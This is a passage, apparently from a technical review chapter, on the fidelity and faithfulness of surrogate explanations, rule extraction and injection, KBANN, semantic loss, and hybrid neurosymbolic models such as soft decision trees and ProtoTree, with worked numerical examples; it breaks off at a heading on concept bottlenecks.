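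Fidelity can also differ between groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fitted small decision trees and other explanations to models trained on four datasets, then measured fidelity separately by sex or race. For a neural network predicting which law students would pass the bar exam, the tree's lowest fidelity for any racial group was 11.5 percentage points below its average. For networks predicting income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, the shortfall was only about 1 point. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, and giving each group equal weight when fitting the trees did not reliably close the gap.

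One of their follow-up tests resembles the bank example. They retrained the intensive-care models on inputs that carried little information about sex, and the models then predicted death for only about 3% of patients. Fidelity gaps were at most 0.6 points when measured by simple agreement, but the gap between men and women reached 6.6 points for the trees when measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random case the network put in one class above a random case it put in the other, so "approve everyone" would score 50%, the same as guessing.

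Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that unequal fidelity can distort an audit for bias. The surrogate's gap in approval rates between two groups differs from the network's gap by exactly the difference in the surrogate's average error between those groups. Suppose the network approves 90% of group A and 80% of group B. The surrogate copies it perfectly for group A but approves an extra 8% of group B. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, so the bank looks nearly even-handed. If group B makes up a fifth of applicants, the surrogate's overall fidelity is still 98.4%.

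### Same outputs, different computation

Even a surrogate that matches the network in every group may rely on different inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, took a model that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend, and fitted three rule sets to it. They compared the rule sets on defendants held out of training:

| Inputs in the rule set | Fidelity |
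|---|---|
| Race, gender, earlier jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% |
| Earlier jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% |
| None of these four | 97.3% |

The model was itself a rule set, so the researchers could be sure what it used. It did not use jail terms or missed court dates. The rule set that revealed the use of race and gender beat the one that concealed it by only 0.7 points, too small a margin for choosing between two explanations. Yet 88% of the law students who saw the concealing version said they would trust the model, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the model itself.

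Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still name the wrong input. In their proof, two inputs, x1 and x2, are always equal. The model outputs 1 when x2 is at least zero, and the explanation outputs 1 when x1 is at least zero. They agree on every case, but the explanation names x1 when the model uses x2.

The mistake comes to light only if the inputs stop moving together. If both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with correlation ρ, the two formulas agree on a share of cases equal to

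1 − arccos(ρ)/π

The surrogate agrees with the network in 100% of cases when the correlation ρ between the inputs is 1, 86% when it is 0.9, 67% when it is 0.5, and 50% when the inputs are unrelated. If a bank moved into a region where postcode and race, for example, were less closely linked, its surrogate could match the network less often even though the network had not changed.

Researchers who study the internals of networks have the same problem with their own tools, which Sawant and Krejčí call mechanistic faithfulness. They discuss transcoders, substitute networks trained to imitate one layer of a transformer. A transcoder can predict the layer's output accurately while relying on shortcuts or memorised cases, and then fail on unfamiliar data. One proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, also trains the substitute to respond to small changes in the input as the original does. Jacobian matching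 wouldn't work for an ordinary decision tree, because the tree's output is constant except at its thresholds, where it jumps.

A rule can also describe the outputs of two networks without describing how either one produces them. In one standard test, a language model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom came in, and Tom handed the keys to". A good rule is to drop the name that occurs twice and output the other one. Sawant and Krejčí report that GPT-2 small does this with 26 attention heads, some of which detect the repeated name while others copy the remaining one. Mamba, which has a different architecture, shifts the names along by one position and does the key steps in a hidden state at its 39th layer.

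To test a claim about how a network works internally, a researcher has to change something inside it and check whether the output changes as predicted. A surrogate fitted to the network's outputs makes no such predictions, because none of its parts correspond to parts of the network.

### Extracting a second time

A slightly different data sample can change a tree's first test, and then every test below it can change too. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warned that people's understanding of a network may therefore depend more on the sample used to grow the tree than on the network. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) raised the same concern about earlier work, which mostly reported how well trees predicted without checking whether a second extraction would produce the same structure.

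Some of this instability is easy to remove by querying the network more, because it can label any number of invented cases. Suppose two candidate trees give different answers on one case in ten, and the first matches the network on 55% of those cases, so its fidelity is one percentage point higher. With 1,000 queries, the minimum TREPAN considered before choosing a test, the worse tree comes out ahead about 15% of the time. With 10,000, that happens less than 0.1% of the time.

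*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) gives a procedure for choosing a stable tree. It treats two trees as the same explanation if they test the same input features in the same positions, even if their thresholds differ. The procedure finds the best tree of each structure, tests whether the top tree's advantage over the others could be due to chance, and generates more cases until the choice is stable or the sample reaches a set limit.

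More queries only help to find the best tree of a given kind for a given population, and the analyst still has to choose the kind. In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) compared four algorithms that put a small formula in each leaf instead of a fixed answer. They assessed fidelity, interpretability and stability, and made different recommendations for different users.

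Fidelity also depends on the population. The tree disagrees with the network on a 55-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 170, one of the ten patients in the health-risk table. Suppose such patients make up 30% of another clinic's cases instead of 10%, with the others in the same proportions as before. The tree's fidelity then falls from 80% to 62%, though neither the tree nor the network has changed. Stan and colleagues list as a limitation of both rules and trees that they must be extracted again when the data drift.

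### Rudin's case for replacing the network

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. A surrogate that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which explanations are wrong has no reason to trust any of them.

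Rudin also objects that a surrogate may use different inputs from the model it imitates. The example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replied that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the race term in a linear model may reflect only race's correlations with age and criminal history. Rudin prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

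For high-stakes decisions, Rudin therefore recommends starting with a model that people can read. Such a model need not be less accurate when the inputs are already meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. A list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

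Anyone who can run the network can also run the surrogate on the same case and discard the explanation if the two disagree, which weakens the point about the wrong 10%. In the health-risk table, this check would flag both patients the tree gets wrong.

But the check can't detect a wrong reason behind a matching answer. Both the network and the tree rate the 72-year-old non-smoker with a blood pressure of 150 "high". According to the tree, lowering the pressure to 140 would change the answer to "low". The network's score at 140 is 0.22, which is still "high", and its answer changes only below about 136. The tree passes the check but gives the patient the wrong target. The check therefore doesn't answer Rudin's objection about unfaithful reasons, which is the more serious of the two.

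Several replies dispute the recommendation. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* points out that readable models fail on many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease results offer some support, since their network was 13.5 points more accurate than a tree learned directly from the data. But the tree that TREPAN extracted from the network recovered 10.8 of those points. A hospital that accepted the remaining 2.7-point loss could replace the network with the extracted tree, and the tree's fidelity to the network would no longer matter. The directly learned tree also came from C4.5, an old algorithm, and a better readable model might have narrowed the gap without any network.

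Another reply is that some networks are already in use, and inspectors have to audit them as they are. Stan and colleagues recommend extraction when an organisation needs to explain a network's decisions without retraining it. They also recommend that the organisation record the model version, the data, the time of extraction, and the fidelity and coverage achieved.

The need is real, but it doesn't make the surrogate more reliable. ProPublica was auditing a system it could not replace, and on Rudin's account a surrogate misled it. An inspector who can query the network can run a better test by changing only an applicant's recorded race and seeing whether the answer changes. Surrogates are useful for suggesting which inputs to test, but on the evidence of the bail experiment, they should not be used to rule out that a model uses a particular input.

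*No silver bullet* objects to Rudin's approach on the grounds that readable models need explaining too, because the reasons people read off them can contain any number of unnecessary conditions. In the health-risk tree, for example, the path for the 72-year-old reads "over 60, non-smoker, blood pressure above 140, therefore high". "Non-smoker" is irrelevant, since a smoker of that age would also be rated "high". Programs can find and remove such conditions efficiently in trees and rule lists, so the objection is a better reason to add such a program to Rudin's approach than to abandon it.

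### Exact extraction and its cost

An explanation can sometimes match its model perfectly, contrary to Rudin's premise. If every input is yes or no and every neuron outputs only 0 or 1, the network computes a logical function that a program can rewrite without error. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) rewrote such networks as decision diagrams in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*.

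A binary decision diagram resembles a decision tree, but its branches can rejoin. *BDD4BNN* (2021), a framework for analysing networks of this type, defines it as a graph without cycles in which each node tests one variable, always in the same order, and each path ends in 0 or 1. Take the neuron from the previous section that fires when at least two of A, B and C are active:

```
A:   no -> B0    yes -> B1
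B0:  no -> 0     yes -> C
B1:  no -> C     yes -> 1
C:   no -> 0     yes -> 1
```

B0 and B1 both test B, but B1 applies when A is active. Two routes lead to the same test of C, which a tree would have to include twice. The saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. For the rule "at least 10 of these 20 inputs are active", the diagram needs 110 tests, while a tree needs 352,716 leaves and a plain rule set needs 184,756 rules.

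The diagram is small because it only records how many inputs are active so far. If the weights differ, it has to record the running sum instead. Small whole-number weights produce few different sums, but with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of inputs has its own sum. The computation needed to compile a single neuron with the method of Shi and colleagues therefore depends on the size of the weights as well as the number of inputs.

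A whole network is harder because the diagram may have to track every hidden neuron at once. In the worst case, ten neurons that each count up to 100 active inputs would require it to track about 10²⁰ combinations of counts, but many combinations may lead to the same result and merge. Shi and colleagues obtained compact representations in their experiments using a more flexible kind of diagram that can branch on a whole formula instead of a single input.

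An exact diagram can settle questions that a surrogate can't. For a fixed order of inputs, each logical function has only one fully merged diagram, so an inspector could set the race input to each of its two values and compare the resulting diagrams. If they are identical, changing that input alone would not change the decision for any possible applicant. Shi and colleagues used their diagrams to measure robustness, roughly how many inputs must flip before the output changes. Two networks trained on the same handwritten digits had very high accuracy but differed greatly in robustness.

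Networks with continuous inputs also have exact equivalents if their neurons are piecewise linear, as in the health-risk network. Aytekin put the general result in 2022 as the claim that neural networks are decision trees. Each hidden neuron is either off, and contributes nothing, or on, and contributes a weighted sum. A tree can first test which neurons are on and then apply the one linear formula that remains:

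```
0.6a + 1.0s + 0.5b > 0?
  no  -> low
  yes -> -0.4a + 0.8s + 0.2b > 0?
           no  -> high if 0.6a + 1.0s + 0.5b > 0.5, else low
           yes -> high if 0.88a + 0.44s + 0.36b > 0.5, else low
```

This tree agrees with the network on every possible patient. The first "no" leads straight to "low" because the score cannot exceed −0.5 when h1 is off. Writing out the scores on that branch also explains the odd result about young smokers. With h1 off and h2 on, the score is 0.28a − 0.56s − 0.14b − 0.5, so smoking lowers it by 0.56, the same drop seen earlier from −0.64 to −1.20.

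The price is that each test is now a weighted sum, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues call an oblique rule, and the reader has to do the network's arithmetic. The number of cases also explodes. A layer of *k* neurons has 2ᵏ patterns of on and off. Geometry rules out some of them when there are few inputs:

| Neurons in one hidden layer | Patterns (2ᵏ) | Most that can occur with 3 inputs | Most that can occur with 20 inputs |
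|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 10,701 | 6.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 166,751 | 7.1 × 10²⁰ |

Craven and Shavlik's 1996 experiments used networks with at most 40 hidden neurons. Even with three inputs, a network of that size could need a tree with more than 10,000 linear formulas, and further layers multiply that number. Some researchers avoid the problem by building networks that people can read exactly from the start.

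## How is symbolic knowledge injected, and does that explain anything?

Injection is the reverse of extraction: it puts rules into a network. Ciatto and colleagues found three strategies in the literature, all about equally common. Structuring builds the network to mirror the knowledge. Embedding turns the knowledge into numbers and supplies them as input. Guided learning changes the training so that it penalizes the network for breaking the rules.

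### Structuring: from rules to a network and back

The best-documented example of structuring is KBANN, the early system that lays out neurons to copy given rules. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, give the exact recipe. Each rule becomes a neuron. A condition that must be true gets a connection of weight ω, and a condition that must be false gets −ω. They found that ω = 4 works well. The neuron's output is

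1 / (1 + e^−(sum − bias))

where the sum adds up the weighted inputs. The output is therefore near 1 when the sum is well above the bias and near 0 when it is well below. For an AND rule with *P* positive conditions, the bias is (*P* − ½)ω, so the neuron fires only if every condition holds. For an OR, the bias is ω/2, so one condition is enough.

The two health-risk rules from earlier, "over 60 AND smoker" and "over 60 AND hypertensive", translate like this:

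```
r1:   4·over60 + 4·smoker        bias 6
r2:   4·over60 + 4·hypertensive  bias 6
high: 4·r1 + 4·r2                bias 2
```

Before any training, the network already gives the same answers as the rules:

| Over 60 | Smoker | Hypertensive | r1 | r2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.99 | high |
| yes | yes | no | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | high |
| yes | no | no | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 | low |
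| no | yes | yes | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 | low |

Each rule needs its own neuron. If all three inputs fed a single neuron with weights of 4 and a bias of 6, it would fire whenever any two were active. It would then fire for a 45-year-old smoker with high blood pressure, whom neither rule covers.

KBANN then adds inputs for features that an expert considers relevant but the rules don't mention, and it connects neighbouring layers with links of weight zero. It also shifts every weight by a tiny random amount. Ordinary training on examples can then strengthen the new links or weaken the old ones.

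A network built from rules gives confident answers before training, and squared error, the standard penalty at the time, hardly corrects a confident answer even when it is wrong. Towell and Shavlik instead used cross-entropy, a logarithmic penalty. When an output is 0.01 and should be 1, cross-entropy produces a correction more than 100 times as large as squared error does.

The last stage extracts the revised rules from the trained network. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) start from the clusters of similar weights described earlier. They replace the weights in each cluster with their average, drop the clusters that never affect a unit's output, readjust the biases and write what remains as M-of-N rules. Suppose training has raised the weight of the link from "smoker" to r2 from zero to 3.9, while the other two weights are now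 4.0 and 4.1 and the bias is still 6. The three weights average 4.0, so the doctor can now read the network's revision of the rule it was given, r2, as "at least 2 of (over 60, smoker, hypertensive)".

### What KBANN did with DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the cycle on two problems from molecular biology. In the first, the network had to recognise promoters from a stretch of 57 DNA letters. The 14 starting rules came from the biological literature and, on their own, recognised none of the 53 promoters among the 106 examples. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA when it makes a protein. The starting rules classified 61% of these examples correctly, mostly by labelling examples "neither".

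| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the starting rules | 50% | 61% |
| KBANN's lead over an ordinary network, few training examples | about 20 points | about 20 points |
| KBANN's lead, largest training set | about 4 points | about −2 points |
| Extracted rules' agreement with the network, training examples | 99% | 93% |
| The same, only where the network was wrong | 10% | 31% |

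Even rules that fail as a classifier can help a network learn. On promoters, KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while an ordinary network needed more than 50. The advantage shrank as the data grew, and on splice junctions it reversed. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept the network from finding a solution very different from the one encoded in the rules.

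Wrong rules can be worse than no rules. In the 1993 paper, Towell and Shavlik gave KBANN deliberately damaged rules for an artificial problem where the correct answer is "yes" when exactly two of six conditions hold. With seven of the 15 damaged versions, the network could not learn even its training examples. An ordinary network with no prior knowledge reliably learned the whole problem from 47% of the possible cases. None of the damage was severe, and some versions just swapped one necessary condition for an irrelevant one.

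The nine rules extracted from the promoter network, which had about 3,000 connections, were as accurate on new examples as the network itself, to within statistical error. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky", since several compare weighted counts of matching DNA letters with a threshold. But they contain two findings that a biologist could use. The extracted rules accept a partial match to a pattern, whereas the starting rules required every letter to match. And after training, the network no longer used the starting rules' condition that the DNA have a suitable shape ("conformation").

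The last row of the table shows the same problem as TREPAN's promoter trees. The extracted rules matched the network well when its predictions were right, but poorly when they were wrong. The rules were sometimes more accurate than the network, which Towell and Shavlik attribute to extraction removing weak connections that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. But the rules seldom show why the network made a particular mistake.

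Towell and Shavlik also assume that training did not change what each neuron stands for, because the names in the extracted rules come from the rules that the neurons originally represented. One such name is "minus-35", a region where a protein binds to the DNA. They found that the meanings were usually stable in their networks, but cite earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general.

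### Embedding: knowledge as another input

Embedding gives the network symbolic knowledge as extra input, without changing the network's structure. The knowledge is often a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each link two things by a named relation, such as "smoking – increases the risk of – stroke". Nearly half of the injection methods that Ciatto and colleagues reviewed use such graphs.

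A network can't take a symbolic fact such as "smoking increases the risk of stroke" directly, so a separate procedure first assigns a list of numbers to each item and relation. In one common scheme, the numbers for the first item plus those for the relation should come close to the numbers for the second item. With invented values, smoking (0.2, 0.5) plus "increases the risk of" (0.6, −0.1) exactly equals stroke (0.8, 0.4). If lung cancer is (0.8, 0.5), the sum is also close to it, and a program might propose "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a missing fact. Many embedding methods are meant to find missing facts like this, not to explain a classifier.

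A health-risk network could receive the two numbers for smoking along with the patient's age and blood pressure. The smoking numbers would be a distributed representation, like h1 and h2 in the first section. The fact was readable before the conversion, but the network receives only the numbers and may learn to give them no weight. Someone who knows which facts went in still has to find out whether they affected the answer.

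### Guided learning: deriving the semantic loss

Guided learning usually adds a penalty L_sym to the training loss, giving the formula L + λ·L_sym from the first section. The designer has to turn a logical condition, which is either true or false, into a quantity that training can reduce gradually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use probability to do this in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*.

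Suppose a network has three outputs, one each for "cat", "dog" and "horse", and exactly one should be true. Treat the outputs as the probabilities of three independent coin tosses. Some results of the tosses satisfy the condition and others don't. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of the results that do:

L_sym = −log P(condition holds)

With outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, three results satisfy "exactly one":

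```
only cat:    0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
only dog:    0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
only horse:  0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024
total                          0.582
```

The loss is −log 0.582, or about 0.54. It would be zero if the condition were certain to hold. Other outputs give:

| Cat | Dog | Horse | P(exactly one) | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.582 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.822 | 0.20 |
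| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.822 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 |

The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so it also works on unlabelled pictures. For the outputs in the first row, the loss falls if "cat" rises or if either of the others drops. Training on an unlabelled picture therefore pushes the network further towards the answer it already favours. This helps if the network has learned enough from the labelled examples for that answer to be right more often than not.

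The table also shows two limits of semantic loss. If the picture shows a cat, the third row is confidently wrong but has the same loss as the second, because the condition doesn't specify which animal is present. And a network that is unsure whether the picture shows a cat or a dog, as in the last row, has a higher loss than one that is confidently wrong. Independent outputs cannot represent "one or the other, but not both", so the loss penalizes reasonable uncertainty as a partial violation of the condition.

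Xu and colleagues used the "exactly one" condition to train networks on handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs, with labels for only some of the images. The added term brought standard networks close to the best results of the time. They also used the term for answers with more structure, such as rankings and paths, and the networks became significantly better at predicting both. A ranking of four items, for example, gives each item a different position. A network with an output for every pairing of item and position has 16 outputs and 65,536 possible answers, of which only 24 are rankings.

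Adding up the probabilities of all valid answers soon becomes impractical. For example, the condition "at least 10 of these 20 outputs are true" has 616,666 valid combinations, but its decision diagram, of the kind described in the previous section, has only 110 tests. Starting from the bottom, a program computes the chance of ending at "true" from each test, which is *p* times the chance on the "yes" branch plus (1 − *p*) times the chance on the "no" branch, where *p* is the probability of a "yes". The value at the top is the probability used in the loss.

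### Learning from a teacher that follows the rules

Rules can also enter through the answers that the network learns to copy. In 2016, Zhiting Hu and colleagues proposed building the teacher out of the student. At each stage of training, the teacher takes the network's current probabilities and lowers those of answers that break a rule:

teacher(*y*) ∝ student(*y*) · e^(−*C*) if *y* breaks the rule, and student(*y*) otherwise

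where *C* sets the strength of the rule. The student then learns from a mixture of the teacher's answer and the recorded one.

For the 62-year-old smoker, the rule gives "high" but the training record is labelled "low". Suppose the student network starts with a probability of 0.30 for "high", and *C* = 2. The teacher multiplies the 0.70 for "low" by e^−2, which gives 0.095, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, so its probability for "high" is 0.76. If the record and the teacher count equally, the student's target is halfway between 0 and 0.76, or 0.38. The teacher's probability for "high" rises as the student's does, and if training could set this patient's probability freely, the student would settle at 0.42 and still answer "low".

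By then, the teacher would assign "high" a probability of 0.84. A hospital could use the teacher instead of the student for predictions, but computing each answer would then involve the rule, as in a hybrid design.

Ordinary teachers, such as a fixed rule set or decision tree, work similarly but without the feedback. Stan and colleagues report that these teachers often let a student network learn from less data. They also warn that the student inherits its teacher's limitations and biases, and that rules can guide it only on the cases the rules cover.

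### Soft penalties and hard constraints

The semantic loss and the teacher are both soft constraints, so the network can still break the rule, as it did with a small λ in the first section. A hard constraint prevents this. In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues designed a final layer that fits onto any neural network and guarantees that the network's predictions satisfy given constraints.

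A simplified version of the idea uses the same three animals. The layer discards every result that breaks the condition and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

| | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Only cat | 0.504 | 0.866 |
| Only dog | 0.054 | 0.093 |
| Only horse | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| None, or more than one | 0.418 | 0 |

The network can no longer output "cat and dog", however badly it has learned. It can still represent uncertainty by giving "only cat" and "only dog" a probability of one half each. The layer of Ahmed and colleagues can represent more complicated dependencies between outputs than this sketch, and the network can still be trained as a whole.

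A guarantee that a network obeys a constraint is useful only to the extent that the constraint is correct. "Exactly one animal" may be true by definition, if someone selected the pictures that way, but a medical rule has exceptions. If a rule covers a fifth of patients and is wrong for one in ten of them, a network that must obey it will be wrong about at least 2% of all patients, however much data it is trained on. A soft penalty would let the network depart from the rule in those cases when the data supports doing so, though the network might also break the rule where it is right.

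In their 2026 review, Stan and colleagues conclude that logical penalties and constraints on shape, such as "a higher income never lowers the credit score", can enforce the desired property with only small changes in accuracy. This is encouraging, but the studies they reviewed use widely varying evaluation methods, and accuracy can fall only slightly on average while falling sharply where the rule is wrong. They recommend that researchers report how often a network satisfies its constraints alongside its accuracy. Accuracy alone would not show whether the injection had worked, particularly with soft penalties.

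### Does a satisfied rule explain the answer?

Ciatto and colleagues argue that injection doesn't explain a network. In their view, extraction makes a network less opaque, while injection bypasses the need for transparency. If a network follows rules that people trust, they can predict what it will do without knowing how it works.

Stan and colleagues count three products of injection as explanations: satisfied constraints, internal features that training has aligned with named concepts, and the rules a teacher used. For networks trained on data or labels from a symbolic system, however, they note that explanations are not guaranteed at prediction time unless the training included symbolic reasons or someone also applies extraction.

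We can test both positions on a network that satisfies a rule for an unrelated reason. Of 1,000 hypothetical patients, 100 are smokers over 60. The doctor injects "IF age > 60 AND smoker THEN high" through a penalty. All 100 have had a lung scan, as have 60 of the other patients, and the scan is one of the network's inputs. The trained network answers "high" for every patient who has had a scan and does not use age or smoking.

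This network satisfies the rule for every patient in the data, so a report of "constraint satisfied, 100%" would be true. But it would mislead the doctor about why a 67-year-old smoker was rated "high". A network that rated everyone "high" would get the same report. The error becomes apparent when the network outputs "low" for a 65-year-old smoker who has never had a scan.

Aligned concepts don't solve this problem either. The designer could train part of the network to indicate whether the patient smokes, and it might be right every time because smoking is among the inputs, but the rating would still come from the scan. As with the probes described earlier, finding a concept inside a network does not show that the network uses it.

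A teacher's rule accurately explains the teacher's answer, but it explains the student's answer only as well as a surrogate's rule would. One can measure how often the teacher and student agree, but in this example they would agree on all 100 smokers over 60 for different reasons.

By this test, Ciatto and colleagues are right that injection alone does not explain an answer. But their alternative, doing without transparency, fails on the same network. The doctor trusted the rule and the network followed it throughout training, but the network's behaviour for the next patient was still unpredictable.

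The penalty can close this gap because it needs no recorded outcomes. The designer can invent smokers over 60 who have had no scan and penalise the network whenever it rates one of them "low", which removes the advantage of the shortcut. If a hard constraint covers every possible patient, the doctor can be sure that the network's answers depend on age, smoking or both, unless it rates everyone "high". This is because anyone it rates "low" would have to be rated "high" if they were a smoker over 60 and nothing else about them changed.

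This is a fact about the network's behavior that no surrogate fitted to a sample of its answers can guarantee. But it explains only what would change a "low" rating, not why a particular patient was rated "high". The network may have other ways of reaching "high", and may have used one of them even for a smoker over 60.

KBANN's promoter network was built with the rule that a promoter needs the right conformation, but the trained network did not use this condition, so quoting the injected rules would have explained it incorrectly. Towell and Shavlik discovered this by extracting the rules again after training. Magnini (2026), in *Symbolic Knowledge Injection & Extraction for Autonomous Learning*, gives the two methods the same roles: injection gives the learning an external structure, and extraction lets people inspect, verify and refine it.

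## What makes a design hybrid, and is its trace a true explanation?

In a hybrid design, every prediction passes through a symbolic step. This differs from rule injection, where a network's outputs can satisfy the rule even if the network doesn't use it. But the trace of the symbolic step explains a hybrid's answer only if it covers the whole computation and the symbols mean what their names suggest.

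### Three ways of connecting the parts

Stan and colleagues describe three recurring patterns, which a single system can combine.

In a pipeline, a neural network converts the raw input into symbols and a separate reasoner computes the output from them. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) gives the example of NS-VQA, which answers questions about pictures. Asked how many red cubes there are, such a system would list the objects with their colours and shapes, pick out the red cubes and count them, and these steps would be its trace.

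Another pipeline, described by Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025) in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, detects misleading posts that combine text and images. Its networks estimate the probabilities that the image was altered, that it contradicts the text, and that it comes from another context. A single rule then classifies the post as fake if any of the three is true. The system was a few points less accurate than an opaque competitor, which probably benefited from more advanced vision models.

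The second pattern builds the symbolic structure into layers that training can adjust. An ordinary test such as "age > 60" jumps from false to true, so a small change in the threshold usually leaves the output unchanged and doesn't show which way to adjust the threshold. A soft test, such as "older" in the hybrid health-risk model, instead returns a degree between 0 and 1. The trace is the path through a tree, or the rules that applied and how strongly each one did.

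In the third pattern, one part calls the other as needed. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves and calls neural networks to judge the positions. Delvecchio and colleagues describe a system for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in which a neural learner sends records of its play to a logic solver. The solver builds the smallest chart of states and transitions that fits the records, and the learner uses the chart to choose what to try next. The system learned tasks on which conventional learners made no stable progress. A trace for this pattern lists the calls and their results but may not explain the neural judgements. For example, AlphaGo's search shows which moves it considered, but not why a network rated one position above another.

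### A decision tree with soft tests

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced the yes-or-no tests of a tree with probabilities. At node *i*, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

*p*ᵢ(*x*) = σ(β(*x*·*w*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ))

where *w*ᵢ contains one weight for each input, *b*ᵢ shifts the threshold, and β sets how sharp the decision is. The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its leaf. Each leaf contains a fixed set of class probabilities, which training learns along with the weights.

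Training adjusts the whole tree at once. At first, some nodes got stuck sending nearly every case down the same branch, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches. They weakened the penalty towards the bottom of the tree, where an uneven split may be correct.

One version was trained on the recorded answers and another on a mixture of those answers and a neural network's predictions. The second version is a borderline case between extraction and a hybrid.

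| Task | Tree trained on data | Tree trained with network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Outcome of Connect 4 games | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Capital letters, from numerical features | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The network's help closed about half the gap on digits, but only a sixth of it on letters.

A soft tree can predict in two ways, and the choice determines whether a single path explains the answer. Suppose a patient reaches three leaves of a soft health-risk tree with these probabilities:

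| Leaf | Chance of reaching it | Probability of "high" at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Older, hypertensive | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Older, not hypertensive | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The most probable leaf gives "low", but the weighted average of all three leaves is 0.565, which gives "high". No single path explains the averaged answer, and in a tree of depth 8 the average depends on all 255 tests. Frosst and Hinton found averaging only slightly more accurate, so they used the most probable leaf, whose path is a complete explanation of the prediction.

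That explanation isn't necessarily easy to read. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, the path has eight tests, each a weighted sum of 784 inputs. Some tests make sense when displayed as pictures. One node near the bottom of a smaller tree separates 3 from 8 by checking the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. This works because digits sit in roughly the same place in every image, unlike birds in photographs.

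### ProtoTree: testing for a piece of a picture

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, built a soft tree whose tests look for parts of objects. A convolutional network first turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers. Every node of the tree stores a prototype, which is a list of the same kind. The node finds the patch closest to its prototype, at distance *d*, and takes the "present" branch with probability

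*p* = e^−*d*

A perfect match gives 1, and a distance of 0.69 gives one half. After training, the method replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image, so a reader can see what the node compares. The replacement barely changed accuracy because the prototypes were already very close to real patches.

Nauta and colleagues tested ProtoTree on 200 species of bird and 196 types of car. They compared it with ProtoPNet, an earlier network that adds up similarities to prototypes without arranging the prototypes in a tree.

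| Model | Bird accuracy | Bird prototypes | Car accuracy | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 86.1% | 1,960 |
| One ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 86.6% | 195 |
| Five ProtoTrees, averaged | 87.2% | 1,008 | 91.5% | 977 |
| Best opaque model compared | 87.5% | none | 93.8% | none |

Matching the opaque models on birds takes five trees, and a reader may then have to follow 45 tests. With one tree, the most probable path has 8.3 tests on average and never more than nine. Following only this path gives the same answer as the full soft calculation for 99.9% of the bird images, so here the path leaves out almost nothing that affects the answer.

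The meaning of the tests is less certain. One tree distinguished a Gray Catbird from a Black Tern by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water behind them. Nauta and colleagues reasonably count this as a strength, since the tree revealed a bias that would have been hidden in an opaque network. But they also found that people could not always tell why the model rated a patch as similar to a prototype. A picture of a red chest doesn't show whether the node responds to colour, shape or texture. Prototypes near the root, which affect the most images, were sometimes the least clear.

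### Concept bottlenecks: giving the steps names

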